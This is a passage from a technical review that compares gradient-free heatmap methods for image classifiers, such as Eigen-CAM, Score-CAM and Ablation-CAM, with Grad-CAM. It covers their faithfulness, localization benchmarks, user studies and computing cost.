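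SSIM can also overstate the similarity between maps, because structure from the input can survive the randomization. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. With other measures, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed most on convolutional networks, but the paper adds that sensitivity to the weights does not imply faithfulness. Grad-CAM's maps, for example, change under randomization but still highlight an animal that cannot affect the network's output.

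### A map that does not move under attack

Muhammad and Yeasin changed the prediction instead of the weights. They altered photographs with DeepFool, an algorithm that searches for a very small change to a picture that makes a classifier switch to another class. In the two examples they show on VGG-16, the Grad-CAM maps changed with the prediction, as did those of CNN Fixations, a method that traces strong activations back to the picture. The Eigen-CAM maps were almost identical before and after, and still marked the object. They infer that adversarial noise affects the classification layers more than the convolutional ones.

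Two pictures are weak evidence, and the inference would be doubtful even with many more, because the first component can stay the same while the features change. In the small layer with two dog positions and one cat position, suppose the logit for "dog" is half the sum of the two dog channels and the logit for "cat" is 1.8 times the sum of the cat channel. The logits are 4 and 3.6, so the prediction is "dog". An attack that raises the cat activation from 2 to 3 increases the "cat" logit to 5.4 and changes the prediction, altering only the convolutional features. The dog pattern is still the strongest, with a squared singular value of 16 against 9 for the cat, so the Eigen-CAM map remains 2.8, 2.8, 0, 0.

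The comparison with Grad-CAM may also be uneven. Software usually makes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class, so after a successful attack the map is for a different class and should look different. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the class fixed, and Grad-CAM still located the dog and the cat in an altered photograph that VGG-16 labelled "airliner".

Muhammad and Yeasin count the unchanged map as robustness, which is fair if the purpose is to find the object, since the object has not moved and a box drawn from the map would still be in the right place. But the same result is a defect when explaining a prediction, because the network gave two different answers and the map does not show what made the difference.

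*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) discusses attacks that aim to make a model predict the wrong class while leaving the heatmap unchanged. The paper argues that if such attacks are easy, they raise doubts about whether the heatmap is faithful to the classification, with serious consequences in uses such as medical diagnosis. With Eigen-CAM, an attacker may not need to design the attack to preserve the heatmap, since ordinary DeepFool images left it almost unchanged.

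A shift in the heatmap can also alert a user to an adversarial attack. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) describes heatmaps as a way to spot adversarial images, and cites earlier work in which the region marked by gradient-based maps shifted consistently under attack in every model. In Muhammad and Yeasin's two examples, a user could have noticed the attack from the Grad-CAM map but not from the Eigen-CAM map.

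## Agreement with object boxes and human judges

Localization tests compare the heatmap with a box or outline that people drew, which gives an advantage to a map that stays on the object when the label changes. Eigen-CAM's best published results come from such a test.

### Eigen-CAM's boxes on ImageNet

Muhammad and Yeasin used Eigen-CAM to draw a box on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They kept the positions where the heat was above a threshold of 5 to 15 percent of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. Such a box normally counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a human-drawn box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box inside the human-drawn one with 80 percent of its width and height has an IoU of 0.64 and passes, while one with 60 percent of each has an IoU of 0.36 and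 fails.

The table gives the error rates in percent.

| Network | Eigen-CAM | Grad-CAM | CAM | CNN Fixations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.0 | 71.2 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| VGG-16 | 47.7 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 55.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 46.3 | 74.3 | 60.1 | 57.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.1 | 75.3 | 55.4 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 55.3 | 64.8 | 48.3 | 54.3 |

Eigen-CAM has the lowest error on four of the five networks, but on ResNet-101 it is 7 points worse than CAM. On DenseNet-121 it beats CAM by only 0.3 points, although Muhammad and Yeasin report an improvement of 2.7 percent.

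Muhammad and Yeasin copied most of their figures for rival methods from *CNN Fixations* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017). They say they did not copy the Grad-CAM figures, but these are also identical to those in the older paper. Mopuri and colleagues warn that the CAM figures for AlexNet and VGG-16 are not comparable with the others, because they come from altered and retrained networks. The Eigen-CAM paper repeats the figures without this warning.

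### Misclassified pictures count only against the rivals

Mopuri and colleagues count a picture as correct only if the network's top class and the box are both right, so a misclassified picture is an error however good its heatmap. Muhammad and Yeasin scored Eigen-CAM on all pictures without requiring the correct class. They mention that the rival methods' figures cover only correct predictions, but still present the difference as an improvement.

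For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues report the same localization error, 56.5 percent, alongside a classification error of 30.4 percent. The network therefore classified 69.6 percent of the pictures correctly, and 43.5 percent had both the right class and the right box. Grad-CAM's box was thus right for about 62 percent of the correctly classified pictures, while Eigen-CAM's was right for 52 percent of all pictures. If Grad-CAM, computed for the true class, also gave the right box for 30 percent of the misclassified pictures, its overall error would be lower than Eigen-CAM's.

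Scoring Eigen-CAM by the same rule as its rivals also removes its lead. If its boxes were equally accurate for correctly and incorrectly classified pictures, 36 percent would have both the right class and the right box, an error of 64 percent. The true error may be somewhat lower, since pictures that are easy to classify are probably also easier to localize.

The thresholds differed as well. Muhammad and Yeasin varied Eigen-CAM's threshold from network to network without explaining how they chose it. For Grad-CAM, Mopuri and colleagues used the original paper's threshold of 15 percent. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, call fixed thresholds misleading because the best value depends heavily on the data and the network.

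Such details seem to have a large effect on the errors in the table. GoogLeNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101 all have linear heads, so CAM and Grad-CAM should agree at the last layer, yet the two methods' errors differ by 14 to 20 points. The difference must come from the threshold, the target layer, the ReLU or the software. It is larger than Eigen-CAM's biggest lead over the best rival, which is 12 points.

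### One main object near the middle

Choe and colleagues also tested a baseline that uses no network and places a round blob in the centre of every picture. Its boxes were correct for 52.5 percent of the ImageNet pictures, compared with 61.1 to 65.3 percent for CAM, depending on the network. These scores don't depend on whether the picture was classified correctly, and they use the best threshold for each method.

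Eigen-CAM's error on VGG-16 was 47.7 percent, so 52.3 percent of its boxes were correct, about the same as for the blob. Of the other four networks, Eigen-CAM did better than the blob only on GoogLeNet, where 53.7 percent of its boxes were correct. The comparison is rough because Eigen-CAM might do better with the best threshold for each network. But it shows that an error below 50 percent on this test is not strong evidence that a method has found the object.

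The test also suits a method that ignores the class, because each picture has labelled objects of only one class. The method never has to find the cat in a picture where the dog causes more activity. Wang and colleagues found that objects commonly fill most of the picture, and a box around the whole picture passes whenever the true box covers at least half of it.

### The share of heat inside the box

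Wang and colleagues tried to make the task harder for Score-CAM. They removed pictures in which the object filled more than half of the area, kept only those with a single box for the target class, and chose 500 at random. They also changed the measure. The existing "pointing game" checks only whether the hottest point of the map falls inside the box. Their energy-based version uses all the heat:

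Proportion = heat inside the box / heat in the whole map

Score-CAM put 63.7 percent of its heat inside the object's box, compared with 49.3 percent for Grad-CAM++ and 48.1 percent for Grad-CAM. An older method that searches for the best mask reached 56.1 percent, and RISE reached 36.3 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that Score-CAM's maps are less noisy.

A uniform map's score would equal the box's share of the picture, which is at most 50 percent here. Wang and colleagues don't report the average box size or the score a centred blob would get, so it is unclear how far the 63.7 percent exceeds what a map could achieve without the network.

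The energy-based measure favours small hot spots. A map that marks only a dog's nose scores 100 percent, although a box drawn around the nose would fail the IoU test. Faint heat in the background also lowers the score. Suppose the object's box covers a quarter of the picture, and the heat averages 0.6 inside it and is 0.1 everywhere else. The score is 67 percent. If software subtracts 0.1 from every pixel so that the lowest value becomes zero, the score rises to 100 percent, even though the pixels' ranking by heat hasn't changed. RISE may have scored low partly for this reason, because averaging random masks leaves some heat almost everywhere.

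### Ten judges and 250 pictures

Desai and Ramaswamy asked ten people to compare Ablation-CAM's maps with Grad-CAM's for 250 pictures, with the option of answering that the two were the same. Ablation-CAM scored 130.8, Grad-CAM 62.8 and "same" 56.4. These scores add up to 250, so they are probably the average number of pictures per person for each answer. If so, people preferred Ablation-CAM for 52 percent of the pictures and Grad-CAM for 25 percent.

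This preference is clear, but it may be for tidier maps, since Ablation-CAM's heat is more concentrated. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, and in later discussions they attributed their preference for the winning method to its clear and crisp presentation.

Desai and Ramaswamy also asked people to name the class that a visualization showed. People were right 73.6 percent of the time with Ablation-CAM and 65.4 percent with Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues had introduced this kind of study using pictures containing exactly two labelled categories. They showed 43 online workers a visualization for one of the two categories and asked which one it showed. The workers were right 61.2 percent of the time with Grad-CAM.

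Asking judges to name the class that a map explains is a better test than asking which map they prefer, because the question has a right answer and requires the maps for two classes to differ. With two options, Eigen-CAM would average 50 percent, because its map is the same for both classes and any answer is right for only one of them.

However, the naming studies showed people each heatmap multiplied by the gradient-based outlines of guided backpropagation, not the heatmap alone. The heatmap determines which outlines remain visible, but the outlines supply much of the detail that people recognise. The 73.6 percent result therefore depends partly on gradients, even though the heatmap itself was made without them.

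Another study by Selvaraju and colleagues came closer to testing whether people can learn something about a model from explanations. They showed 54 workers visualizations from AlexNet and from the more accurate VGG-16, using only pictures that both networks had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. VGG-16 averaged 1.27 with Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation combined, and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. People could identify the better network from the explanations, but guided backpropagation produced most of this effect without the Grad-CAM heatmap.

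The recent user studies in *ShapBPT* and *MorphoSHAP* (2026) include Grad-CAM but none of the three gradient-free methods. In *MorphoSHAP*, participants first named the class from a heatmap, choosing among four classes and "Not sure". They then saw the original picture with its correct label and picked the clearest and most accurate explanation, with instructions to favour maps that highlighted the relevant pixels without being too broad. Participants could judge from the picture and label which pixels were relevant to the object, but not which ones the network used.

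### When the evidence is not the object

Boxes have the same limitation. Choe and colleagues illustrate it with ducks, which people usually photograph on water. Suppose the probability of "duck" is 0.9 given a patch showing the duck's head, 0.4 given a patch of water and 0.3 given a patch showing the feet. A heatmap that matches these values ranks the water above the feet. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so the map cannot yield the duck's exact outline. Choe and colleagues prove that this happens whenever some part of the background is stronger evidence for the class than some part of the object.

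*endoExplain* (Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco, 2026) tested heatmaps for a classifier of colonoscopy pictures, using 1,000 pictures with outlined polyps to check whether the hottest point of each map fell inside the polyp. Among the 172 pictures that EfficientNet-B0 scored at 0.90 or higher, the hottest point fell outside the polyp in 4.1 percent of cases with Eigen-CAM, 5.8 percent with HiResCAM and 50.6 percent with Grad-CAM.

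Eigen-CAM's result shows that the layer's strongest activity was nearly always on the polyp, but the score may have depended on something else. Of the 721 polyp pictures used for training, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, while the 1,000 outlined pictures showed ordinary polyps. In a separate test, all 18 false alarms were pictures of dyed tissue left after a polyp's removal. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco consider this consistent with the classifier having partly learned to recognise signs of the procedure. If so, a map that marks the polyp may not show the reason for the score.

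The large gap between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM is also odd. EfficientNet-B0 has a linear head, so the two methods should give the same map at the layer directly before the pooling. The gap suggests an earlier target layer or a difference in the software. The ranking of the methods also varied between networks, so Eigen-CAM's low figure may not hold for other networks.

### Birds, pets and chest X-rays

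Other recent studies compare Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM with Grad-CAM using outlines or boxes. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) used ConvNeXt-Base on collections of bird and pet images. *Attention Lattice Adapter* (2025) used the same bird collection, and Khadka and colleagues used 1,000 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. In the table, "overlap" is the average IoU and "peak" is the share of maps whose hottest point is on the object, and higher is better for both.

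| Source | Test | Grad-CAM | Score-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shu | birds, overlap | 0.401 | 0.576 | – |
| Shu | birds, peak | 0.614 | 0.544 | – |
| Shu | pets, overlap | 0.294 | 0.470 | – |
| Shu | pets, peak | 0.379 | 0.409 | – |
| *Attention Lattice Adapter* | birds, overlap | 0.161 | 0.160 | – |
| Khadka and colleagues | X-rays, overlap | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.059 |

Score-CAM covers the object much better than Grad-CAM in Shu's tests, but its hottest point falls on the bird less often. In the other two studies, it does no better than Grad-CAM. Its overlap on the same bird collection is 0.576 in one paper and 0.160 in the other, so the network and procedure matter more than the choice between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM.

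In a second comparison in *Attention Lattice Adapter*, Score-CAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on localization, with an overlap of 0.200 against 0.218, but better on the masking tests. Its insertion score was about twice as high (0.377 against 0.186) and its deletion score, where lower is better, was about half as high (0.033 against 0.060).

On the chest X-rays, only about 9 percent of the pixels that Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM highlighted were inside the radiologists' boxes, and the differences between the three methods are too small to matter. XGrad-CAM should match Grad-CAM at the last layer of DenseNet-121, but it had an overlap of 0.049, and its difference from Grad-CAM is larger than any among the three. DD-CAM had an overlap of 0.263. Low overlap could mean that the heatmaps are wrong or that the network relied on something outside the boxes, and this test can't distinguish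 the two.

*Winsor-CAM* (2025) also includes Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM in an IoU comparison, but its new method has an adjustable setting that the older two lack. The experiment uses eleven values of this setting on each picture. Choosing the value with the highest IoU for each picture would require knowing where the object is.

### Finding objects as a goal in itself

For some purposes, a map only needs to locate the object, whether or not the network used it to make its prediction. Drawing boxes by hand takes more work than labeling whole pictures, so researchers have long tried to get boxes from networks trained only on labels. A doctor may also want a map that shows where a polyp is, even if the network based its score on something else. For these uses, localization is the right standard, and Eigen-CAM's independence from the classification head can be an advantage.

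Eigen-CAM could be especially useful for locating objects that the classifier has no class for, because its map does not depend on a class score. Mopuri and colleagues studied this task by using networks trained on ImageNet to propose one box per picture in PASCAL VOC, whose categories differ from those in training. They did not test Eigen-CAM, which appeared three years later.

Even for this purpose, Choe and colleagues give reasons for caution. Choosing a threshold or another setting well requires some pictures with boxes, and those boxes may be more useful for training. They trained a simple localization model on ten pictures with boxes per class for ImageNet and five per class for the bird collection. It located 66.3 percent of the ImageNet objects on average, compared with 63.5 percent for CAM, and 92.0 percent of the birds, compared with 68.8 percent. One or two pictures per class were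 enough to beat CAM on the birds, but ImageNet required eight to ten per class, or roughly 10,000 pictures with boxes, so heatmaps remain attractive there when no boxes are available.

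## Computing cost and cheaper variants

On a graphics card, Score-CAM takes a few seconds to make one heatmap, while Grad-CAM takes a few hundredths of a second. Score-CAM is slower mostly because it runs the network many more times. Ablation-CAM can avoid most of its extra computation by storing the feature maps, and several newer variants reduce the number of runs.

### Counting the runs

In a forward pass, a picture goes through the network once. Nearly all the work is multiply-adds, in which the computer multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Based on the layer sizes, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 15.5 billion multiply-adds in VGG-16 and 4.1 billion in ResNet-50. The heads account for only a small part of these totals, with 0.12 billion for VGG-16's three fully connected layers and 0.002 billion for ResNet-50's single one.

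The table shows how many billions of multiply-adds one heatmap takes. The target layer is the last convolutional layer, which has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50.

| Method | What it runs | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | one forward pass and a matrix decomposition | 15.5 | 4.1 |
| Grad-CAM | one forward and one backward pass | 16 to 46 | 4 to 12 |
| Ablation-CAM, feature maps stored | one forward pass, then the head once per channel | 79 | 8 |
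| Ablation-CAM, nothing stored | one forward pass, then the whole network once per channel | 7,900 | 8,400 |
| Score-CAM | one forward pass, then the whole network once per channel | 7,900 | 8,400 |

Score-CAM needs about the same amount of computation on both networks, because ResNet-50 has four times as many channels but each pass takes about a quarter of the work. Score-CAM can't reuse any layer's output, because every mask changes the pixels that the first layer receives.

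Ablation-CAM changes only the target layer, so everything before it stays the same. Storing the feature maps reduces the computation to the equivalent of about five forward passes on VGG-16 and two on ResNet-50. Some open-source code saves much less because it stores the target layer's output but still runs all the earlier layers for every channel. If a user selects only the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, this code runs nearly the whole network 512 times. Selecting the entire convolutional part as the target layer avoids this.

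Ablation-CAM needs no reruns when the network's head is linear. Removing a channel lowers the logit by the channel's class weight times its average activation, so calculating every drop for ResNet-50 takes 2,048 multiplications. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer is linear up to its ReLU, so software can calculate each channel's contribution to that layer once and subtract it from the stored total. Only the later layers then need rerunning, which reduces the computation from 79 billion to about 26 billion multiply-adds, or 1.7 forward passes.

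Grad-CAM's computation is given as a range because the backward pass can stop at different layers. If it stops at the target layer, it takes no more computation than running the head. Software often continues to the first layer and also computes gradients for the network's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

Eigen-CAM's decomposition adds little arithmetic. For VGG-16, one way to find the first component starts by computing products between all pairs of the 196 positions, which takes about 20 million multiply-adds, roughly a thousandth of a forward pass. The decomposition may take longer than this count suggests, since graphics cards handle such calculations less efficiently than convolutions.

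### Batches

The masked pictures in Score-CAM don't depend on each other, so software can run many of them in one batch. Batching doesn't change the number of multiply-adds, but it saves time because it uses arithmetic units on the graphics card that a single small picture would leave idle, and because the card reads the network's weights from memory once per batch instead of once per picture.

Ablation-CAM has to read an especially large amount of weight data on VGG-16, because the head has 124 million weights and each run uses every one of them once. At four bytes per weight, 512 separate runs read about 250 gigabytes, which running them in batches of 32 reduces to 8 gigabytes.

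Processing masked pictures in larger batches takes more memory. An early layer of VGG-16 produces 64 maps of 224 by 224 positions, which take up 13 megabytes per picture, and the graphics card must hold a layer's input and output at the same time. A batch of 32 masked pictures therefore needs about 0.8 gigabytes for these maps, and all 512 together need 13 gigabytes, more than many consumer cards have. Ablation-CAM needs far less memory if it starts from stored feature maps, because one altered copy of the target layer's maps takes 0.4 megabytes and all 512 copies fit into 0.2 gigabytes.

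### Measured times

*Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) and *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) each propose a faster method and compare its running time with those of older methods. The table gives their results in seconds per picture, along with those of Fu and colleagues and Dekdegue and colleagues.

| Source | Network and graphics card | Grad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | Score-CAM | Cheaper variant |
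|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | VGG-16, Titan Xp | 0.021 | 0.735 | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50, RTX 2080 Ti | 0.03 | – | 2.46 | Group-CAM, 0.09 |
| Feng and colleagues | probably AlexNet, RTX 3070 | 0.078 | 2.206 | 4.647 | Cluster-CAM, 0.382 |
| Dekdegue and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 0.028 | – | 4.036 | Group-CAM, 0.498 |

Score-CAM took between 60 and 144 times as long as Grad-CAM. For ResNet-50, it needs at least 680 times as many multiply-adds, but the gap in running time is smaller because Grad-CAM's small workload leaves most of the GPU idle. An RTX 2080 Ti can perform about 13 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic would take about 2 of Grad-CAM's 30 milliseconds and at least 1.3 of Score-CAM's 2.46 seconds. Zhang and colleagues don't give a batch size, but they must have run the masked images in batches to come this close to the GPU's limit.

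Feng and colleagues don't give one either, and their Score-CAM was much less efficient. They list 256 runs per picture, which matches the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the smaller of their two networks. A forward pass through AlexNet takes about a sixth of the work of one through ResNet-50. Yet each Score-CAM run took 18 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 milliseconds in the test by Zhang and colleagues. Running the pictures one at a time would explain much of the difference.

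In the test by Fu and colleagues, Ablation-CAM averaged 1.4 milliseconds per channel, so they probably reran only the head or used batches. It was still 35 times slower than Grad-CAM and scored only slightly better when they masked the hottest fifth of each heatmap. In that test, a larger fall in class probability is better, and the probability fell by 48.4 percent with Ablation-CAM and 46.9 percent with Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM reached 49.1 percent and was as fast as Grad-CAM.

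LIFT-CAM replaces Ablation-CAM's reruns with one backward pass and did as well in Jung and Oh's masking tests. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures with VGG-16, its insertion score was 0.471, compared with 0.469 for Ablation-CAM, and both had a deletion score of 0.087. Score-CAM did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, despite its 512 extra runs.

### Grouping and clustering channels

Group-CAM divides the channels into 32 groups and tests one mask per group, so ResNet-50 needs 32 masked pictures instead of 2,048. Within each group, it multiplies the feature maps by their Grad-CAM weights and adds them up. It then sets the lowest 70 percent of the values to zero, rescales the rest and enlarges the result into a mask. A blurred copy of the picture fills the hidden areas. Each mask's weight is the class score of the masked picture minus that of the fully blurred picture, and the heatmap is the weighted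 sum of the masks.

Group-CAM needs only a few groups. On 5,000 pictures, Zhang and colleagues found that the insertion score minus the deletion score was 50.5 with one group, 53.7 with 8, 54.2 with 32 and 54.6 with 256. In their main test, on VGG-19 and all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures, Group-CAM had a better insertion score than Score-CAM (56.8 against 55.1) but a worse deletion score (12.3 against 11.5). The paper's text nevertheless lists Score-CAM among the methods that Group-CAM beats on deletion.

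Group-CAM isn't gradient-free, because its masks start from Grad-CAM weights. Zhang and colleagues also used a version without these weights or the noise filter, and describe the loss in quality as slight.

Group-CAM groups neighbouring channels, although the order of channels in a layer is arbitrary. Reordering the filters, and the next layer's weights to match, would leave every class score unchanged but put different channels in the groups and change the heatmap.

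Ablation-CAM++, as Eshghi and colleagues describe it, groups the feature maps recursively and ablates each group as a unit, which takes fewer runs but can smooth out fine detail. Removing a group measures the joint effect of its channels, so it can detect the importance of interchangeable channels that Ablation-CAM misses. But if one channel raises the logit by 2 and another lowers it by 2, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so the pair looks unimportant.

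Feng and colleagues object that Group-CAM ignores what the channels respond to. Their Cluster-CAM uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to put similar feature maps together, and averages each cluster into one mask. It runs the network on the masked pictures, usually six of them, and keeps only the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring cluster:

heatmap = β · F_best − (1 − β) · F_worst

where F_best and F_worst are the average maps of these clusters and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses.

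On the ImageNet validation images, Cluster-CAM had an Average Drop of 11.6 percent, compared with 12.2 for Score-CAM, 12.4 for Ablation-CAM and 17.9 for Grad-CAM. It needed 43 times fewer masked images than Score-CAM but was only about 12 times faster, because clustering and the first forward pass also take time.

The subtraction can mislead. For a picture of a guenon, an African monkey, the forehead cluster scored highest and the face cluster lowest, so the heatmap marked only the forehead. Feng and colleagues conclude that the face counts against "guenon", but a low score for the face alone shows only that the face isn't sufficient evidence. To show that it counts against the class, they would have to hide the face and see the score rise. The heatmaps also change noticeably with the number of clusters, and the best number varies between pictures.

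### Masking positions instead of channels

Byun and Lee (2024) describe ReciproCAM as a lightweight gradient-free method. It tests positions in the target layer. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* gives the procedure.

According to this 2023 overview, the method keeps the activations of all channels at one position, sets every other position to zero and runs the rest of the network, called the head. The resulting class score is the heatmap value at that position. The method repeats this for 196 positions in VGG-16 and 49 in ResNet-50, running only the head each time. The total is about 40 billion multiply-adds, or 2.6 forward passes, for VGG-16 and hardly more than one forward pass for ResNet-50.

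A summary of the method, *gradient free explanation ai for cnn* (2025), reports that it runs up to 148 times faster than Score-CAM, improves ADCC by 3.72 percent on ImageNet, and has accuracy comparable to Grad-CAM's.

For networks with a linear head, this similarity to Grad-CAM follows from the algebra. If only position j keeps its activations, the average of channel k is A_k(j) / Z, and the logit is

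y_j = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k · A_k(j) + b

Apart from the constants Z and b, this is the value CAM gives the position before the ReLU. With logits, ReciproCAM therefore ranks the positions in such a network in the same order as CAM, and the user could get that ranking from the learned class weights without any reruns.

ReciproCAM is more useful on networks like VGG-16, whose heads treat positions differently, because it scores each position separately instead of spreading one channel weight over the whole map. But it tests each position alone, so it can miss evidence that affects the head's output only in combination. Eshghi and colleagues add that the target layer determines both the resolution and the amount of computation. A layer with 28 by 28 maps, for example, would need 784 runs through a longer part of the network.

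### Choosing channels by gradient

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) developed *gScoreCAM* to produce heatmaps for CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches a picture. The version they used has 3,072 channels in its last convolutional layer, and a larger one has 4,096, so Score-CAM has to run the model thousands of times per picture. gScoreCAM computes the gradient of the caption score, keeps the 300 channels with the highest average gradient and applies Score-CAM only to those. This reduces the number of masked pictures tenfold and makes gScoreCAM about eight times faster than Score-CAM in practice.

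Chen and colleagues report that gScoreCAM locates objects about as well as Score-CAM. They also varied the number of channels. The table gives the percentage of objects located correctly. The measure is stricter for COCO than for ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of ImageNet-style photographs.

| Channels kept | ImageNet-v2 | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest gradients | 49.8 | 15.7 |
| 100 with the highest gradients | 55.0 | 19.3 |
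| 300 with the highest gradients | 56.6 | 20.8 |
| 500 with the highest gradients | 57.4 | 20.9 |
| 300 at random | 55.1 | 18.6 |

Choosing 300 channels at random reduced accuracy by only 1.5 points on ImageNet-v2 and 2.3 on COCO. Most of the saving in computation is therefore possible without gradients.

gScoreCAM uses gradients to choose the channels, so it loses the independence from gradients that motivated Score-CAM. It may discard a saturated channel before testing it. Still, gradients seem to work better for choosing channels than for weighting them. Chen and colleagues measured how well each channel's map overlapped the labelled object, then averaged these overlaps using each method's weights. Grad-CAM's weights gave 0.039, hardly more than the 0.038 from equal weights, while Score-CAM's gave 0.088 and gScoreCAM's 0.094.

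### When the cost matters

A wait of a few seconds rarely matters for a single picture, so a doctor can use Score-CAM to check one scan, and a developer can compare several methods on a handful of the model's mistakes. Explaining several classes also narrows the gap in computing time with Grad-CAM somewhat, because Score-CAM gets every class's score from each masked picture, whereas Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each class.

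Computing time becomes a problem with large image collections. Cai, whose study covered twelve networks, reports that Score-CAM took over 32 hours to process the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on one of them, ResNet-50, while Grad-CAM took 30 minutes.

One minute of video at 25 frames per second has 1,500 frames. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured, Score-CAM would take about an hour to process them, Group-CAM just over two minutes and Grad-CAM 45 seconds. Only Grad-CAM could keep up with a live camera on that card, provided the camera sent no more than about one frame every 30 milliseconds.

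Training with heatmaps takes even more computation. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images with the regions outside the heatmap blurred, making new heatmaps as the network changed. Its accuracy rose from 76.15 to 76.74 percent. For 1.3 million training images, one round of Score-CAM maps would take about 37 days on a single graphics card, compared with less than a day and a half for Group-CAM.

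### Models without gradients

Some deployed models can't provide gradients. Software that runs a trained network on a phone or camera often includes only the operations for a forward pass. *gradient free explanation ai for cnn* recommends ReciproCAM for such devices and for black-box networks.

The recommendation for black boxes does not hold if the user can only send in pictures and receive class scores. ReciproCAM and Ablation-CAM must read the feature maps and feed altered ones into the head. Score-CAM and Eigen-CAM only read the feature maps, which makes them easier to add to a finished model, but they still need access to the target layer. With class scores alone, a user must turn to methods such as RISE, which makes its own random masks. RISE took 38 seconds per picture in the test by Zhang and colleagues, about 16 times as long as Score-CAM.

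Users can also sometimes get a map equivalent to Grad-CAM's even when the deployed model doesn't support a backward pass. If the network has a linear head and the user can read its weights and feature maps, the original CAM formula gives the same heatmap as Grad-CAM from one forward pass. A developer who still has the trainable version of the model can run Grad-CAM on that, although the map may differ from the deployed model's if compression has changed the network's behaviour.
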